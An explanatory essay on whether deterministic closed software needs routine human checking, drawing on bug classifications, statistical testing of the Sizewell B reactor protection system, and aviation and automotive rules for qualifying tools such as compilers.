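# Deterministic closed software and whether people must routinely check its output

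## What deterministic software guarantees and what it does not

Deterministic software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A payroll program given the same figures this morning and this afternoon will calculate the same tax both times. Much commercial software is deterministic, and people mostly use it without checking each result. Few payroll clerks, for example, recalculate a payslip by hand. Much of this software is also closed, which means that customers cannot inspect the source code its programmers wrote because the company keeps it private.

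People disagree about how far determinism justifies the habit of not checking software's output. A common view is that deterministic closed software doesn't need routine checks because it is deterministic. If that is right, a system that may answer the same question differently on different days, as many artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, needs a person watching over it. Otherwise, there must be some other reason to trust deterministic software, which might or might not apply to an AI system.

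### What counts as input

Strictly, a program is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the user's input, the stored state, the configuration, the clock and the hardware are all the same. A clerk could therefore run a deterministic payroll program twice with the same hours worked and get two different payslips. The program may have stored the year's earnings so far, and the employee may have crossed a tax threshold between the two runs. A colleague may have changed the pension settings, or a new tax year may have begun.

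Stored state matters most in practice. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) treats a program's output as a function of its inputs and its internal state. A design flaw can therefore produce a wrong answer at once, or corrupt the state and spoil later answers. Some damage builds up slowly, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al.) lists memory that a program never releases and rounding errors that accumulate. As a result, a copy that has run for weeks may behave differently from one that has just started.

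Hardware is easier to forget. In *Heisenbug*, Walker recalls a case from 1974, when he looked after the operating system of a Univac 1110 mainframe. He wrote a small routine that made the lights on the maintenance panel sweep back and forth whenever the machine was idle. Other sites installed it without trouble, but his own machine began to crash more often. He went through the code and found no explanation. The cause was a weak component in one of the processor's registers. To see the lights, someone had to turn a switch to display that register. This put an extra electrical load on the register, which made the component fail at random. When maintenance staff turned the switch to another register for their own tests, the problem disappeared.

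Deterministic software guarantees the same output only if certain conditions stay the same, and a user of closed software often cannot see all of them or keep them fixed. An overnight update, for example, replaces the program itself.

When the conditions stay the same, testing a deterministic program once on an input shows what it will do with that input from then on. Determinism does not guarantee that the answer is right, since a payroll program that always pays every employee nothing is also deterministic.

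### Right by what standard

To call an output right or wrong, people need a specification, a precise statement of what the output should be for each input. Verification checks whether the software meets its specification. Validation checks whether the software is fit for its intended use, regardless of the specification. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, makes this distinction in its 2002 guidance *General Principles of Software Validation*. Its definition of validation requires objective evidence both that the specifications "conform to user needs and intended uses" and that the software can meet its requirements consistently.

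A program can follow its specification exactly and still do the wrong thing. For example, a specification might start overtime pay after forty hours in a week, while the law where the employer operates requires it after eight hours in a day. A program that follows this specification will pass verification and underpay people. Avižienis et al. call this a specification fault, and note that people may recognise the failure only later, from its consequences. They also acknowledge that failures can be "subjective and disputable", since somebody has to judge what the system should have done.

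Neither activity normally reaches certainty. A program that takes only two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. The FDA accepts that "a developer cannot test forever" and describes validation largely as building a level of confidence, with more effort where a malfunction could do more harm. Makers of a few programs have used mathematical proof to cover every input. For most other programs, testers try only a selection of inputs and cannot be sure the program handles the others correctly.

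### Why a fixed program seems to fail at random

Engineers distinguish two things that are both commonly called bugs: a fault, which is a defect in the program, and a failure, which is a wrong result in use. According to Avižienis et al., a fault stays dormant until some input activates it. It then puts part of the system into a wrong internal state, which they call an error. The error may spread from one calculation to the next, but it causes a failure only if it reaches the output. Often it doesn't, because a later step overwrites the bad value or nothing uses it.

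Suppose the payroll program miscalculates the pension deduction for employees who hold two part-time contracts under different schemes, and is therefore wrong on 1 input in 10,000. Given one of those employees, it produces the same wrong figure every time, yet its failures will seem random to the firm that uses it. Butler and Finelli explain that software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the beginning, and its answer to each input is either correct or incorrect. The randomness comes from the inputs, which arrive in an unpredictable order and occasionally trigger the fault.

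This lets engineers apply ordinary probability to a program that does nothing random. If each input has the same probability *p* of producing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and the chance of none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the payroll program *p* is 0.0001. Over 1,000 typical inputs, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 90 per cent. A vendor who tests the program on 1,000 ordinary payslips will therefore probably find nothing wrong with it. Even after 10,000 payslips, the chance of a clean record is still about 37 per cent.

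The figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on both the program and its operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A hospital with hundreds of part-time staff will run into the fault far more often than a small software company, so test data from the company would be little help in estimating the hospital's failure rate. Butler and Finelli assume a constant *p* to simplify the calculation, and they note that the analysis is harder without that assumption.

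Independence is a doubtful assumption here too, because the same people appear in the payroll every month with nearly the same details. An employee with two contracts gets a wrong payslip in January and again in February, and so does every similar employee at every other firm that runs the same version. Running the program twice and comparing the results does not reveal the error, because both runs produce the same wrong figure. Avižienis et al. point out that identical backup systems give no protection against a fault that always reappears, so engineers need separately designed versions. Butler and Finelli doubt that even this is enough for life-critical systems, because nobody can show by experiment that separate teams' programs fail independently to the degree required.

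### Reproducible and elusive bugs

The payroll fault is a reproducible bug, meaning it occurs every time under conditions that are easy to recreate. Programmers also call this a Bohrbug. Jim Gray, then an engineer at the computer maker Tandem, used the name in a 1985 report, with Niels Bohr's solid, simple atom in mind. But the Jargon File's *Bohr bug* entry describes the conditions as "possibly unknown but well-defined", so a vendor can have a reproducible bug for years without knowing how to trigger it.

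Gray's opposite term was Heisenbug. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay*, Lindsay, an IBM database designer who was there when the word came into use, says it originally meant a bug that goes away when someone tries to look at it. For example, switching on extra logging can shift the timing or the layout of memory so that the fault no longer shows. A wider term, Mandelbug, takes its name from the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate mathematical figure. FOLDOC's *mandelbug* entry (1995) describes a bug whose causes are so complex that its behaviour looks chaotic or even nondeterministic. Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi later made Bohrbug and Mandelbug into a working classification, which they and Nikora applied to spacecraft software in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (2010).

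An elusive bug, or Mandelbug, is a fault whose failures depend on timing, history or environment, so they seem to come and go. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, class a bug as a Mandelbug if it involves at least one "indirect factor" and as a Bohrbug if it involves none. Indirect factors are roughly the conditions around the program, as opposed to the data a user gives it. The distinction is not always easy to apply. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, complains of confusion over the definitions, but estimates that Mandelbugs made up 20 to 40 per cent of the bugs in one product.

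An elusive bug might arise in payroll when two clerks open the same employee's record at the same moment. One raises her salary and the other corrects her address. Each clerk's screen holds a copy of the old record, and each clerk saves the whole copy, so the second save wipes out the change made by the first. Suppose the raise was saved first and lost. The clerk who entered it repeats her steps an hour later, alone, and everything works. If someone had recorded the exact timing and replayed it, the raise would have vanished again. Elusive bugs therefore turn up even in software that most people would call deterministic, because the program repeats its behavior only if all the conditions repeat, and nobody can make them do so.

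*Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs* (Grottke, Kim and colleagues, 2016) says that testing works well against reproducible bugs, or Bohrbugs, and much less well against Mandelbugs. But some reproducible bugs are rarely triggered and still do serious damage. Word Spy's *Bohrbug* entry quotes a 1997 paper by Yi-Min Wang and colleagues, which found that such bugs had caused many network failures with extensive outages. When a Mandelbug causes a failure, the operator can try again, because conditions will probably differ the next time. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) reports that companies successfully use retries, reboots and a switch to an identical copy. None of these helps with the pension fault, because it recurs every time. That repetition is useful only afterwards, when someone has to repair the software.

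That advantage is considerable. Suppose an employee with two contracts complains about a wrong figure. The vendor's developers ask for her record, the program's version number and its settings, and run the calculation on their own machine. If they get the same wrong figure, they can turn on tracing, a running log of the program's internal steps, to find where the calculation goes wrong. Lindsay says this is often the first thing developers try with a reproducible error. After changing the code, they need to run her record only once to see whether its figure is now right.

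Elusive bugs are harder to resolve. Lindsay says that customers whose system breaks down once a week will not agree to crash it again so that the vendor can watch, so vendors save more and more information at the moment of failure. A repair is also hard to confirm because, as the software-testing site Satisfice points out, an unfixed intermittent bug looks exactly like a fixed one for some time.

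Every repair also produces a new program. The FDA holds that after any change, even a small one, the developer must re-establish validation, partly through regression testing, which checks that the change has not caused problems in parts of the software it wasn't meant to affect. Determinism helps here too, because if the old and new versions produce different payslips from the same record under the same conditions, the change is the cause.

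Users of closed software can do very little of this themselves. They can send the vendor a failing record, but they cannot correct the fault or read the code to find which other records reach it. Avižienis et al. warn that off-the-shelf components may have both known and unknown faults, and specifications that are incomplete or even wrong. They define trust as "accepted dependence" and add that people may accept it without thinking, or unwillingly when they have no alternative.

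All of this starts only when someone notices an error and complains. Everyone notices a crash, but a pension deduction that is a few dollars too low looks like any other number on the payslip. The error being reproducible does not help anyone notice it.

### Three kinds of human checking

People who ask whether software needs human checking may mean any of three activities. In an output check, a person examines an individual result before anyone uses it, as when a clerk recalculates a payslip before it is paid. In a sampling audit, a person examines some results after they have been used, selected by a rule such as fifty random payslips each month or every payslip that changed by more than a tenth. Monitoring is automatic or periodic measurement of a system's inputs and error rate while it runs. A payroll office might track how many bank transfers bounce, or set an alert for types of records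 the program has never handled.

Only the output check can stop a wrong payment before it happens, but someone must also spend time checking the 9,999 correct payslips. A random audit of fifty payslips a month takes little time, but it would find the pension fault about once in 200 months. An audit that targeted unusual contracts might find it in the first week. Monitoring the total wage bill would miss the fault, though it would quickly show an update that had underpaid everyone.

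A firm that says nobody checks its payroll usually means that it has stopped checking the output. It may still audit and monitor the system, and employees still read their own payslips. The draft of *Annex 22*, a set of rules for AI in medicine manufacturing from PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates, also distinguishes monitoring from output checks. It asks for regular monitoring of a model's performance and, separately, of whether its inputs still resemble those it was built for. It raises human review of every output as a further measure for models that advise a human operator and have been tested less for that reason.

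### The argument for leaving deterministic software alone

The argument for treating determinism as decisive is that software which always behaves the same way needs validating only once. If it passed its tests last year and nobody has changed it, it would pass them today, so people can leave it alone. A system whose output varies might pass a test one day and fail it the next. On this argument, its past results don't guarantee the next one, so somebody has to keep checking.

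The consultancy EY says standard validation practice in drug manufacturing relies on systems that always give the same output for the same input, and that AI "does not work that way". PIC/S has turned a similar idea into a proposed rule. The draft covers only static machine-learning models, whose parameters stay frozen during use, that also give identical outputs for identical inputs. It would bar all other models, including large language models, from critical manufacturing tasks. If a company uses one of these for a less critical task, qualified staff would have to take responsibility for whether its outputs are suitable. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still describes the text as a draft.

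Part of the argument is clearly sound. An unchanged deterministic program will repeat its past results under the same conditions, so rerunning old tests on it would waste time. The argument is weaker when it moves from tested inputs to untested ones. Imagine a rival to the payroll program that makes mistakes at random, on 1 payslip in 10,000, whoever the employee is. Its chance of getting through 1,000 test payslips without a mistake is also 0.9999 to the power 1,000, the same 90 per cent, so a clean test is equally good evidence about either program's error rate. But the rival's mistakes fall on different people each month and will probably vanish on a second run, while the deterministic program's mistakes recur on the same inputs until somebody finds them, and are then much easier to fix.

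AI software can also be deterministic. EY calls machine-learning models "probabilistic by design", but PIC/S wrote its draft for machine-learning models that always give the same output for the same input. Even for these models, PIC/S proposes monitoring performance and inputs for as long as they are in use, rather than relying on a single validation.

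## A reactor protection system and the limits of failure-free testing

Anyone who can run a program can test it without seeing its code, by giving it inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers. Engineers call this black-box testing. A long enough run of right answers might justify no longer routinely checking the program's output, so people need a way to decide how long is enough. British engineers worked on this problem in the 1990s for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor.

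The reactor is Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk. The computers of its primary protection system read sensors around the plant and shut the reactor down if, say, a pipe breaks and coolant escapes, without anyone checking the decision first. Engineers call any situation that requires a shutdown a demand, and they rate the system by its probability of failure on demand. A second system, which uses no computers, backs up the primary one. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the designers meant the backup to cover only the "less unlikely faults", so the software would work alone against the rarest accidents.

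### What the regulator accepted

The primary system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence showed the system met this requirement. Engineers then reviewed the whole plant's safety and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could claim higher reliability for the simpler backup. The regulator, then called the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, accepted the software at that level based on evidence about the quality of the production process and extensive static analysis, in which analysts study code without running it.

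Engineers then tested the final version of the software with 5,000 simulated demands, according to *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020). The results supported the figure of 1 in 1,000. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022) add in *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* that the tests ran on only one of the system's four hardware divisions. Each test took about five minutes, according to an official study group's report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), so 5,000 tests would take about 17 days of continuous running.

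Accounts differ on whether the regulator required these tests. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe an unnamed reactor whose details match Sizewell B. They write that the operator volunteered the tests and that licensing did not depend on them. Bishop and Povyakalo, in the 2020 paper, count the tests as part of a programme the regulator required. Perhaps the regulator wanted testing but did not trust the resulting reliability figure. Hansard's *Sizewell B* lists "comprehensive testing" among the regulator's demands, while Littlewood and colleagues report that the regulator did not yet consider any numerical demonstration of reliability proven enough to be definitive.

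### Why 4,603 demands

As with the payslips, software that fails on each demand with probability *p* has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of handling *n* demands in a row correctly. Engineers do not know *p*, so they use the test results to infer a limit on it. If *p* were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of 4,603 successes in a row would be 0.999 to the power 4,603, or just under 1 per cent, and a less reliable program would have an even smaller chance. So if software handles 4,603 demands without a failure, either *p* is below 1 in 1,000 or the software had less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Statisticians express this as 99 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. The 5,000 demands at Sizewell B were slightly more than this standard requires.

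For any small target probability of failure, the number of failure-free demands needed for 99 per cent confidence is about 4.6 divided by the target, so a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests.

| Target for *p* | Clean demands needed | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 460,000 | 4.4 years |
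| 1 in a billion | about 4.6 billion | 44,000 years |

Littlewood and colleagues thought that engineers could reach about 1 in 10,000 this way, at considerable expense, but could not improve on that by orders of magnitude. Some countries have asked for a lower probability of failure. STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, quotes a national requirement that the probability of a failed reactor shutdown be below 1 in 100,000 per demand. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* raises the possibility of running many tests at once on simulated hardware, which would shorten the calendar time but would not change the number of tests.

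### When the software fails a test

If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the operator must find and repair the fault, because a regulator will not license a protection system with a known fault. The repaired software is a new program, and someone has to decide how many demands it must handle without failure.

One proposal was to start again with the same test, which is less strict than it sounds. Restarting discards the 999 successes, but Littlewood and Wright object that it also discards the failure. A program that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of passing the test on any one attempt. With 100 attempts and no repairs, it has a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once.

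Littlewood and Wright instead keep a running total of demands and failures since testing began. They use Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior (how likely each value of *p* seems before any testing) and revises it as results arrive. With a prior that treats all values of *p* as equally likely, 99 per cent confidence requires 4,602 demands if there are no failures, almost the same as before. It requires 6,635 demands in total if there is one failure and 8,402 if there are two. The repaired software must therefore handle another 5,635 demands without failure if the first failure came on the 1,000th demand, or another 6,634 if it came on the first.

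This method has the awkward result that a late failure can make the second test shorter than the first. Software that fails on the 4,602nd demand needs only 2,033 more. Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the target as a high probability of getting through a stated number of future demands. Under that rule, every failure, however late, makes the next test longer.

Both methods assume that the repair has made the software no more reliable. Littlewood and Wright defend this assumption by arguing that the fault may have rarely caused failures, in which case removing it changes little. But they concede that their methods are not cautious enough in another respect, because a repair can introduce a new fault much worse than the old one.

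### What the tests take for granted

The calculation holds only if the test demands resemble the real ones. At the reactor that Littlewood and Wright describe, engineers first listed types of accident, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant. For each type they specified details, such as the size and location of a break. They then drew demands at random, according to how often they expected each kind to occur. *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (May, Hughes and Lunn, 1995) warns that test inputs must be physically possible and that their frequencies must also match those in operation. For accidents that have never happened at the plant, those frequencies are estimates.

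Testing also requires a way to recognise wrong results. Testers call this an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is the oracle problem. It is fairly easy to solve for a reactor, since every simulated accident should end in a shutdown. It is harder for a payroll program, because the tester needs the correct tax for each payslip, and a second program that calculates it may contain the same mistakes. An oracle can also be too narrow. Software that shut the reactor down regardless of the sensor readings would pass all 5,000 tests at Sizewell B. Littlewood and colleagues note that the figure of 1 in 1,000 covers only failures to shut down safely when necessary, and that unnecessary shutdowns need a separate limit.

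The program must also stay the same. Littlewood and colleagues treat any change to software, whether to code or to recalibration data, as a design change with potentially unlimited effects. An office that updates its closed software monthly therefore cannot simply add this month's failure-free record to last month's.

Finally, the tests have to be independent of one another. Bishop and Povyakalo consider this reasonable for a reactor because operators normally reset the protection system after each shutdown, so it starts every demand in the same state. Software that runs for months and accumulates stored data does not start each demand in the same state.

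### What determinism adds

Deterministic software gives the same result under the same conditions, so running one demand 5,000 times would count as a single test. Repeats would be informative for a system that fails at random, because it might handle the demand correctly on one run and fail on the next.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that software is discontinuous, which limits what people can conclude from successful tests. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. With software, a passed test is not by itself evidence of how the program will handle a slightly different demand. A program might respond correctly to breaks 10 and 12 centimetres wide and fail at 11, because a programmer mistyped one boundary between two cases.

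Engineers can draw conclusions about untested demands only because they test a random sample of the demands the reactor might face, much as a pollster interviews a few thousand voters to learn about millions. They can infer how often the software will fail, but not which demands it will fail on.

The formula works equally well for systems that fail at random, like the rival payroll program. Engineers can also use it for a machine-learning model with frozen parameters, or for AI-written prescriptions if doctors review enough of them and recognise the errors. Littlewood and colleagues advised against neural networks in high-integrity systems because their behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate. That is a good reason to doubt arguments based on a network's design, but a black-box test does not rely on the design.

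### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets than Sizewell B's. Butler and Finelli take the example of a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average, such a system would run for about 10 billion hours before failing, so engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the system meets its target would take about 46 billion hours of testing without a failure.

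Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which programmers had repaired six programs step by step. The first version of one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs, and the sixth failed on less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after about 17 repairs. But finding the last bug alone would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 19 to 66 years.

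Bayesian statistics leads to a similar limit. With the equal prior described above, software that has run for *t* hours without failing has a probability of

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

of running for another *s* hours without failing. If *s* equals *t*, the result is one half. A year without failure therefore gives even odds of another year without failure, and only about a 9 per cent chance of ten more. An engineer with a more favourable prior would get better odds, but would need evidence from somewhere other than the tests to justify it.

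Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that no available method could show ultra-high reliability before a system went into service. They considered testing, records of debugging, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these raised the reliability that engineers could demonstrate, but not by enough. They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective for a newsletter on safety-critical systems. Such requirements still existed that year, when Bishop and colleagues cited a limit of one failure in a billion hours for some flight-critical systems and one in a trillion hours for some railway signalling.

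The 1993 argument applies to extreme reliability targets, but people sometimes apply it to less demanding ones. In the mailing-list exchange *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, Jones (2025) disputes another engineer's claim that the 1993 paper ruled out advance statistical evidence for safety integrity levels 2 to 4. These levels are bands of required reliability, and level 2 covers failure probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 per demand. The Sizewell B tests reached that level in about 17 days' worth of running, so the claim is too broad for systems that act only on demand.

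### Evidence from outside the tests

British nuclear practice does not rely on statistical testing alone. EDF Energy (2024) describes a safety argument with two "legs", one about how well the manufacturer produced the system and the other about independent checks, which can include statistical testing. The regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), followed functional tests in Germany of the protection system for a newer station, Hinkley Point C (ONR, 2024).

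Mathematical proof can cover inputs that no one has tested. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes the analysis of the Sizewell B code with a tool called MALPAS. The engineering company Atkins (2020) announced that it would use MALPAS for a formal proof of Hinkley Point C's protection software, its largest proof yet with the tool. Atkins called this a necessary step before loading fuel into the reactors.

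But a proof, like any form of verification, cannot reveal a mistake in the specification, such as a shutdown temperature that is too high. Littlewood and colleagues say that the proof tools of the 1990s could handle only part of a programming language, so analysts sometimes had to translate the code first, which could introduce errors. A proof about the source code also assumes that the compiler, which turns that code into machine instructions, works correctly, so some programmers use compilers that come with their own proofs.

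The British Computer Society was not satisfied with the analysis of Sizewell B. Wilkie (1993), in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*, reports that the society complained that the plant depended on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. The society also found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification. A manager at Nuclear Electric, the company building the station, replied that the safety case did not require the software to work perfectly. This was fair, given the backup system and the modest target, but it meant that the company was not claiming to have proved the software free of faults.

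Some engineers argue instead for "probable perfection", the idea that a program may well contain no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably believe this of a simple system with some formal verification. A clean record then strengthens the belief. Suppose an engineer gives a program even odds of being perfect or of failing on 1 demand in 1,000. After 4,603 clean demands, she should be 99 per cent sure that it is perfect. Testing is much less able to distinguish a perfect program from a very good one. If the alternative to perfection is a program that fails once in a million demands, the same record raises her confidence only from 50 to 50.1 per cent.

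Even a few tests can be valuable when the main worry is a gross error. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 2,000. In the worst case, the remaining 1 per cent is the chance that the system always fails, so the expert must allow for an overall failure probability of about 1 in 95. Fifty demands without a failure make such a system very unlikely and improve the worst-case figure to about 1 in 1,750.

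A backup lowers the reliability that the software must reach. The hard-wired backup at Sizewell B had a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If it failed independently of the software, both would fail on about 1 in 10 million of the demands that both cover. Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming this independence, especially when one software system backs up another. They have more confidence in a very simple backup, because engineers can plausibly claim that it is free of certain design faults. The primary system's four divisions, which vote on whether to shut down, are no substitute for a backup if they run identical software.

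Butler and Finelli show how much a system's estimated chance of failure can depend on assuming that its programs fail independently. In their example, three separately written programs run once a second and vote, and each fails on one run in a million. If their failures are independent, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

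Past use is the most familiar reason for trusting software. Littlewood and colleagues mention aircraft software that has run for many years in hundreds of aircraft without failing. They add that such a record gives confidence only after the software has been used, while a regulator has to decide before it enters service. The record is also weak evidence about a new system, even from the same developers, because both the product and the developers' methods will have changed. A protection system builds up its record slowly because real demands on it are rare. Decades of safe reactor operation could provide fewer tests of the shutdown software than engineers can simulate in a day.

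## Compilers and the rule for trusting a tool's output

A reactor protection system may wait years for a real demand, but programmers run compilers all day and hardly ever check what they produce. A compiler translates source code into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Take this line from a payroll program:

`net = gross - tax`

A compiler might turn a line of code that calculates pay after tax into four instructions, which copy the gross pay from memory into the processor, copy in the tax, subtract it from the gross pay and copy the result back to memory.

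Compilers work in stages. The front end reads the source code and rejects anything ungrammatical. The middle end, or optimiser, rewrites the program to run faster, for example by removing a calculation whose result is never used. The back end chooses instructions for a particular type of processor.

Almost nobody reads the machine instructions a compiler produces. A large program can contain millions of them, and once the optimiser has merged and reordered the steps, they no longer match the source code line by line. A person checking them would be slow and would probably make more mistakes than the compiler. Programmers test the finished program instead, and when it misbehaves they usually find the mistake in their own source code. Some people now want to treat AI-written code the same way.

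A wrong instruction in an aircraft's or car's software could kill someone, so both industries have rules about when developers may rely on a tool's output without checking it.

### The aviation rule

Developers of aircraft software generally follow DO-178C, guidance that the standards body RTCA issued in 2011, and its companion document on tools, DO-330. In its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts both documents as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the regulations.

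DO-178C requires many processes, such as checking that source code follows a coding standard. Developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates one of these processes and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means collecting evidence that people can trust it for a stated purpose. The aim is confidence "at least equivalent" to what the replaced process provided, as quoted in *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). According to *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), the committee behind the rule wanted developers to use more tools because automated tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis.

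The amount of evidence depends partly on how critical the aircraft software is. Its level runs from A, where a failure could have the worst effects, to E, which has no requirements. The amount also depends on which of three criteria the tool meets:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so they could insert an error. An example is a code generator, which writes source code from an engineer's diagram.
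- Criterion 2 covers tools that automate one check and whose results developers use to justify skipping a different check or a development step. An example is a proof tool whose results replace some of the tests.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that could fail to detect an error but don't justify skipping anything else. An example is a test tool that turns test cases into detailed test procedures.

The criterion and the software level together determine which of five tool qualification levels (TQLs) applies. TQL-1 is the strictest, and each level adds to the evidence required by the level below it.

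| Level | Example | Main evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| TQL-5 | Test tool for software at any level from A to D | Users define what they need the tool to do, install it and confirm that it does it |
| TQL-4 | Proof tool that replaces some tests of Level A software | Requirements describe all the tool's functions, and tests cover those requirements |
| TQL-3 | Code generator for Level C software | Tests run every statement in the tool's source code |
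| TQL-2 | Code generator for Level B software | Tests make every decision in the code go both ways, and independent reviewers confirm 16 objectives |
| TQL-1 | Code generator for Level A software | Tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and independent reviewers confirm 11 more objectives |

The rules are lighter for checking tools because their errors do harm only when the software being checked already contains a mistake. Suppose a code generator makes a mistake in 1 program in 1,000, and a checking tool misses 1 mistake in 100. If they fail independently, a mistake goes undetected in 1 program in 100,000. But if developers skip another check because of the tool's results, they lose another chance to catch the mistake. Pothon says this is why tools used in this way need more evidence for Level A and B software. Developers who can't obtain that evidence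 may still use the tool at TQL-5, but they must also do the other check.

A compiler seems to meet criterion 1, since its output runs on the aircraft. But developers often don't qualify it, because they verify its output by testing the compiled program against its requirements. For Level A software, they must also verify any machine code that they cannot trace to the source code. So even in aviation, people examine only a small part of the machine code directly.

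### The rule for cars

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, sets two criteria for assessing every tool that developers use. One is tool impact, which is whether a malfunction could matter. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch explain in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* that a tool has no impact (TI1) only if it can neither put a safety-related fault into the product nor fail to detect one. Otherwise its impact is TI2.

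Tool error detection is graded by how confident one can be that something would prevent or reveal the malfunction. Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives the grades as high confidence (TD1), medium confidence (TD2) and anything less (TD3). Tool impact and error detection together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). Tools with no impact get TCL1, as do tools graded TD1. Tools with an impact get TCL2 if they are graded TD2 and TCL3 if they are graded TD3. Only TCL2 and TCL3 tools need qualification, so level 1 is the least demanding here, unlike in aviation.

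Suppose a company uses the same compiler, with the same settings, on two braking controllers. On one project, engineers test the compiled program on the car's processor, checking every requirement and many unusual inputs. On the other, they test the design in a desktop simulation and install the compiled program with hardly any further testing.

| | Compiled program tested thoroughly | Only the simulation tested |
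|---|---|---|
| Could a compiler error affect safety? | Yes (TI2) | Yes (TI2) |
| Would someone catch the error? | Very probably (TD1) | Probably not (TD3) |
| Tool confidence level | TCL1 | TCL3 |
| Qualification needed | No | Yes |

The compiler is the same in both columns, and equally deterministic. It needs qualification on one project because nobody there would notice its mistakes.

To qualify the compiler, the company could use any of four kinds of evidence: a record of similar use, an assessment of how the supplier developed it, tests of the compiler itself, or proof that the supplier followed a safety standard. ISO 26262 recommends different methods depending on the confidence level and how dangerous a failure of the product would be. Some suppliers sell compilers that are already qualified. *Officially Qualified* (Florian and Pietro) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had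 qualified Ferrocene, a compiler for the programming language Rust, under ISO 26262. The announcement covered version 23.06.0, and Ferrocene's developers have since had to keep newer versions certified. *Ferrocene 26.02.0 adds automotive core certification* (Williams, 2026) reports that the 2026 release extended certification to part of Rust's core library, the ready-made code that programs depend on.

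Much depends on the judgement that the project's tests deserve TD1. "High confidence" has no numerical threshold, and a compiler error might affect only an input the engineers never tried.

### Check the output or trust the producer

Both standards rest on the principle that anyone who relies on a tool must either check its output or have good evidence that the tool produces correct output. None of the questions above is about whether the tool is deterministic. An earlier edition of the aviation guidance, DO-178B, did restrict qualification to deterministic tools, but the US regulator later explained that a tool's output could vary as long as every variation was correct.

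Another program can check a tool's output. Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of a tool that compresses a product's files into an archive and might corrupt them. A second tool compares the extracted files with the originals, so nobody has to read them. The comparison catches the corruption whichever step of the compression caused it.

Framatome, a French nuclear company, applies both halves of the principle to its reactor protection software. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how its engineers draw diagrams in which lines connect standard blocks, such as one that adds two signals. A code generator turns each diagram into C source code. A separate program then checks that the code contains exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram, and that each block runs only after the blocks that supply its inputs.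 Delay blocks are a special case because they pass their results to the next cycle. CompCert, a compiler that comes with a mathematical proof, translates the code into machine code only if it passes these checks.

Framatome checks the code generator's output and trusts the compiler because of its proof. The checking program must share no source code with the generator, since a shared fault could cause an error and also hide it. But Berard and Kreckel report a broad consensus in the nuclear industry that each tool in such a chain needs both thorough verification of its output and convincing evidence that it preserves the program's meaning. Framatome still tests the whole system at the end.

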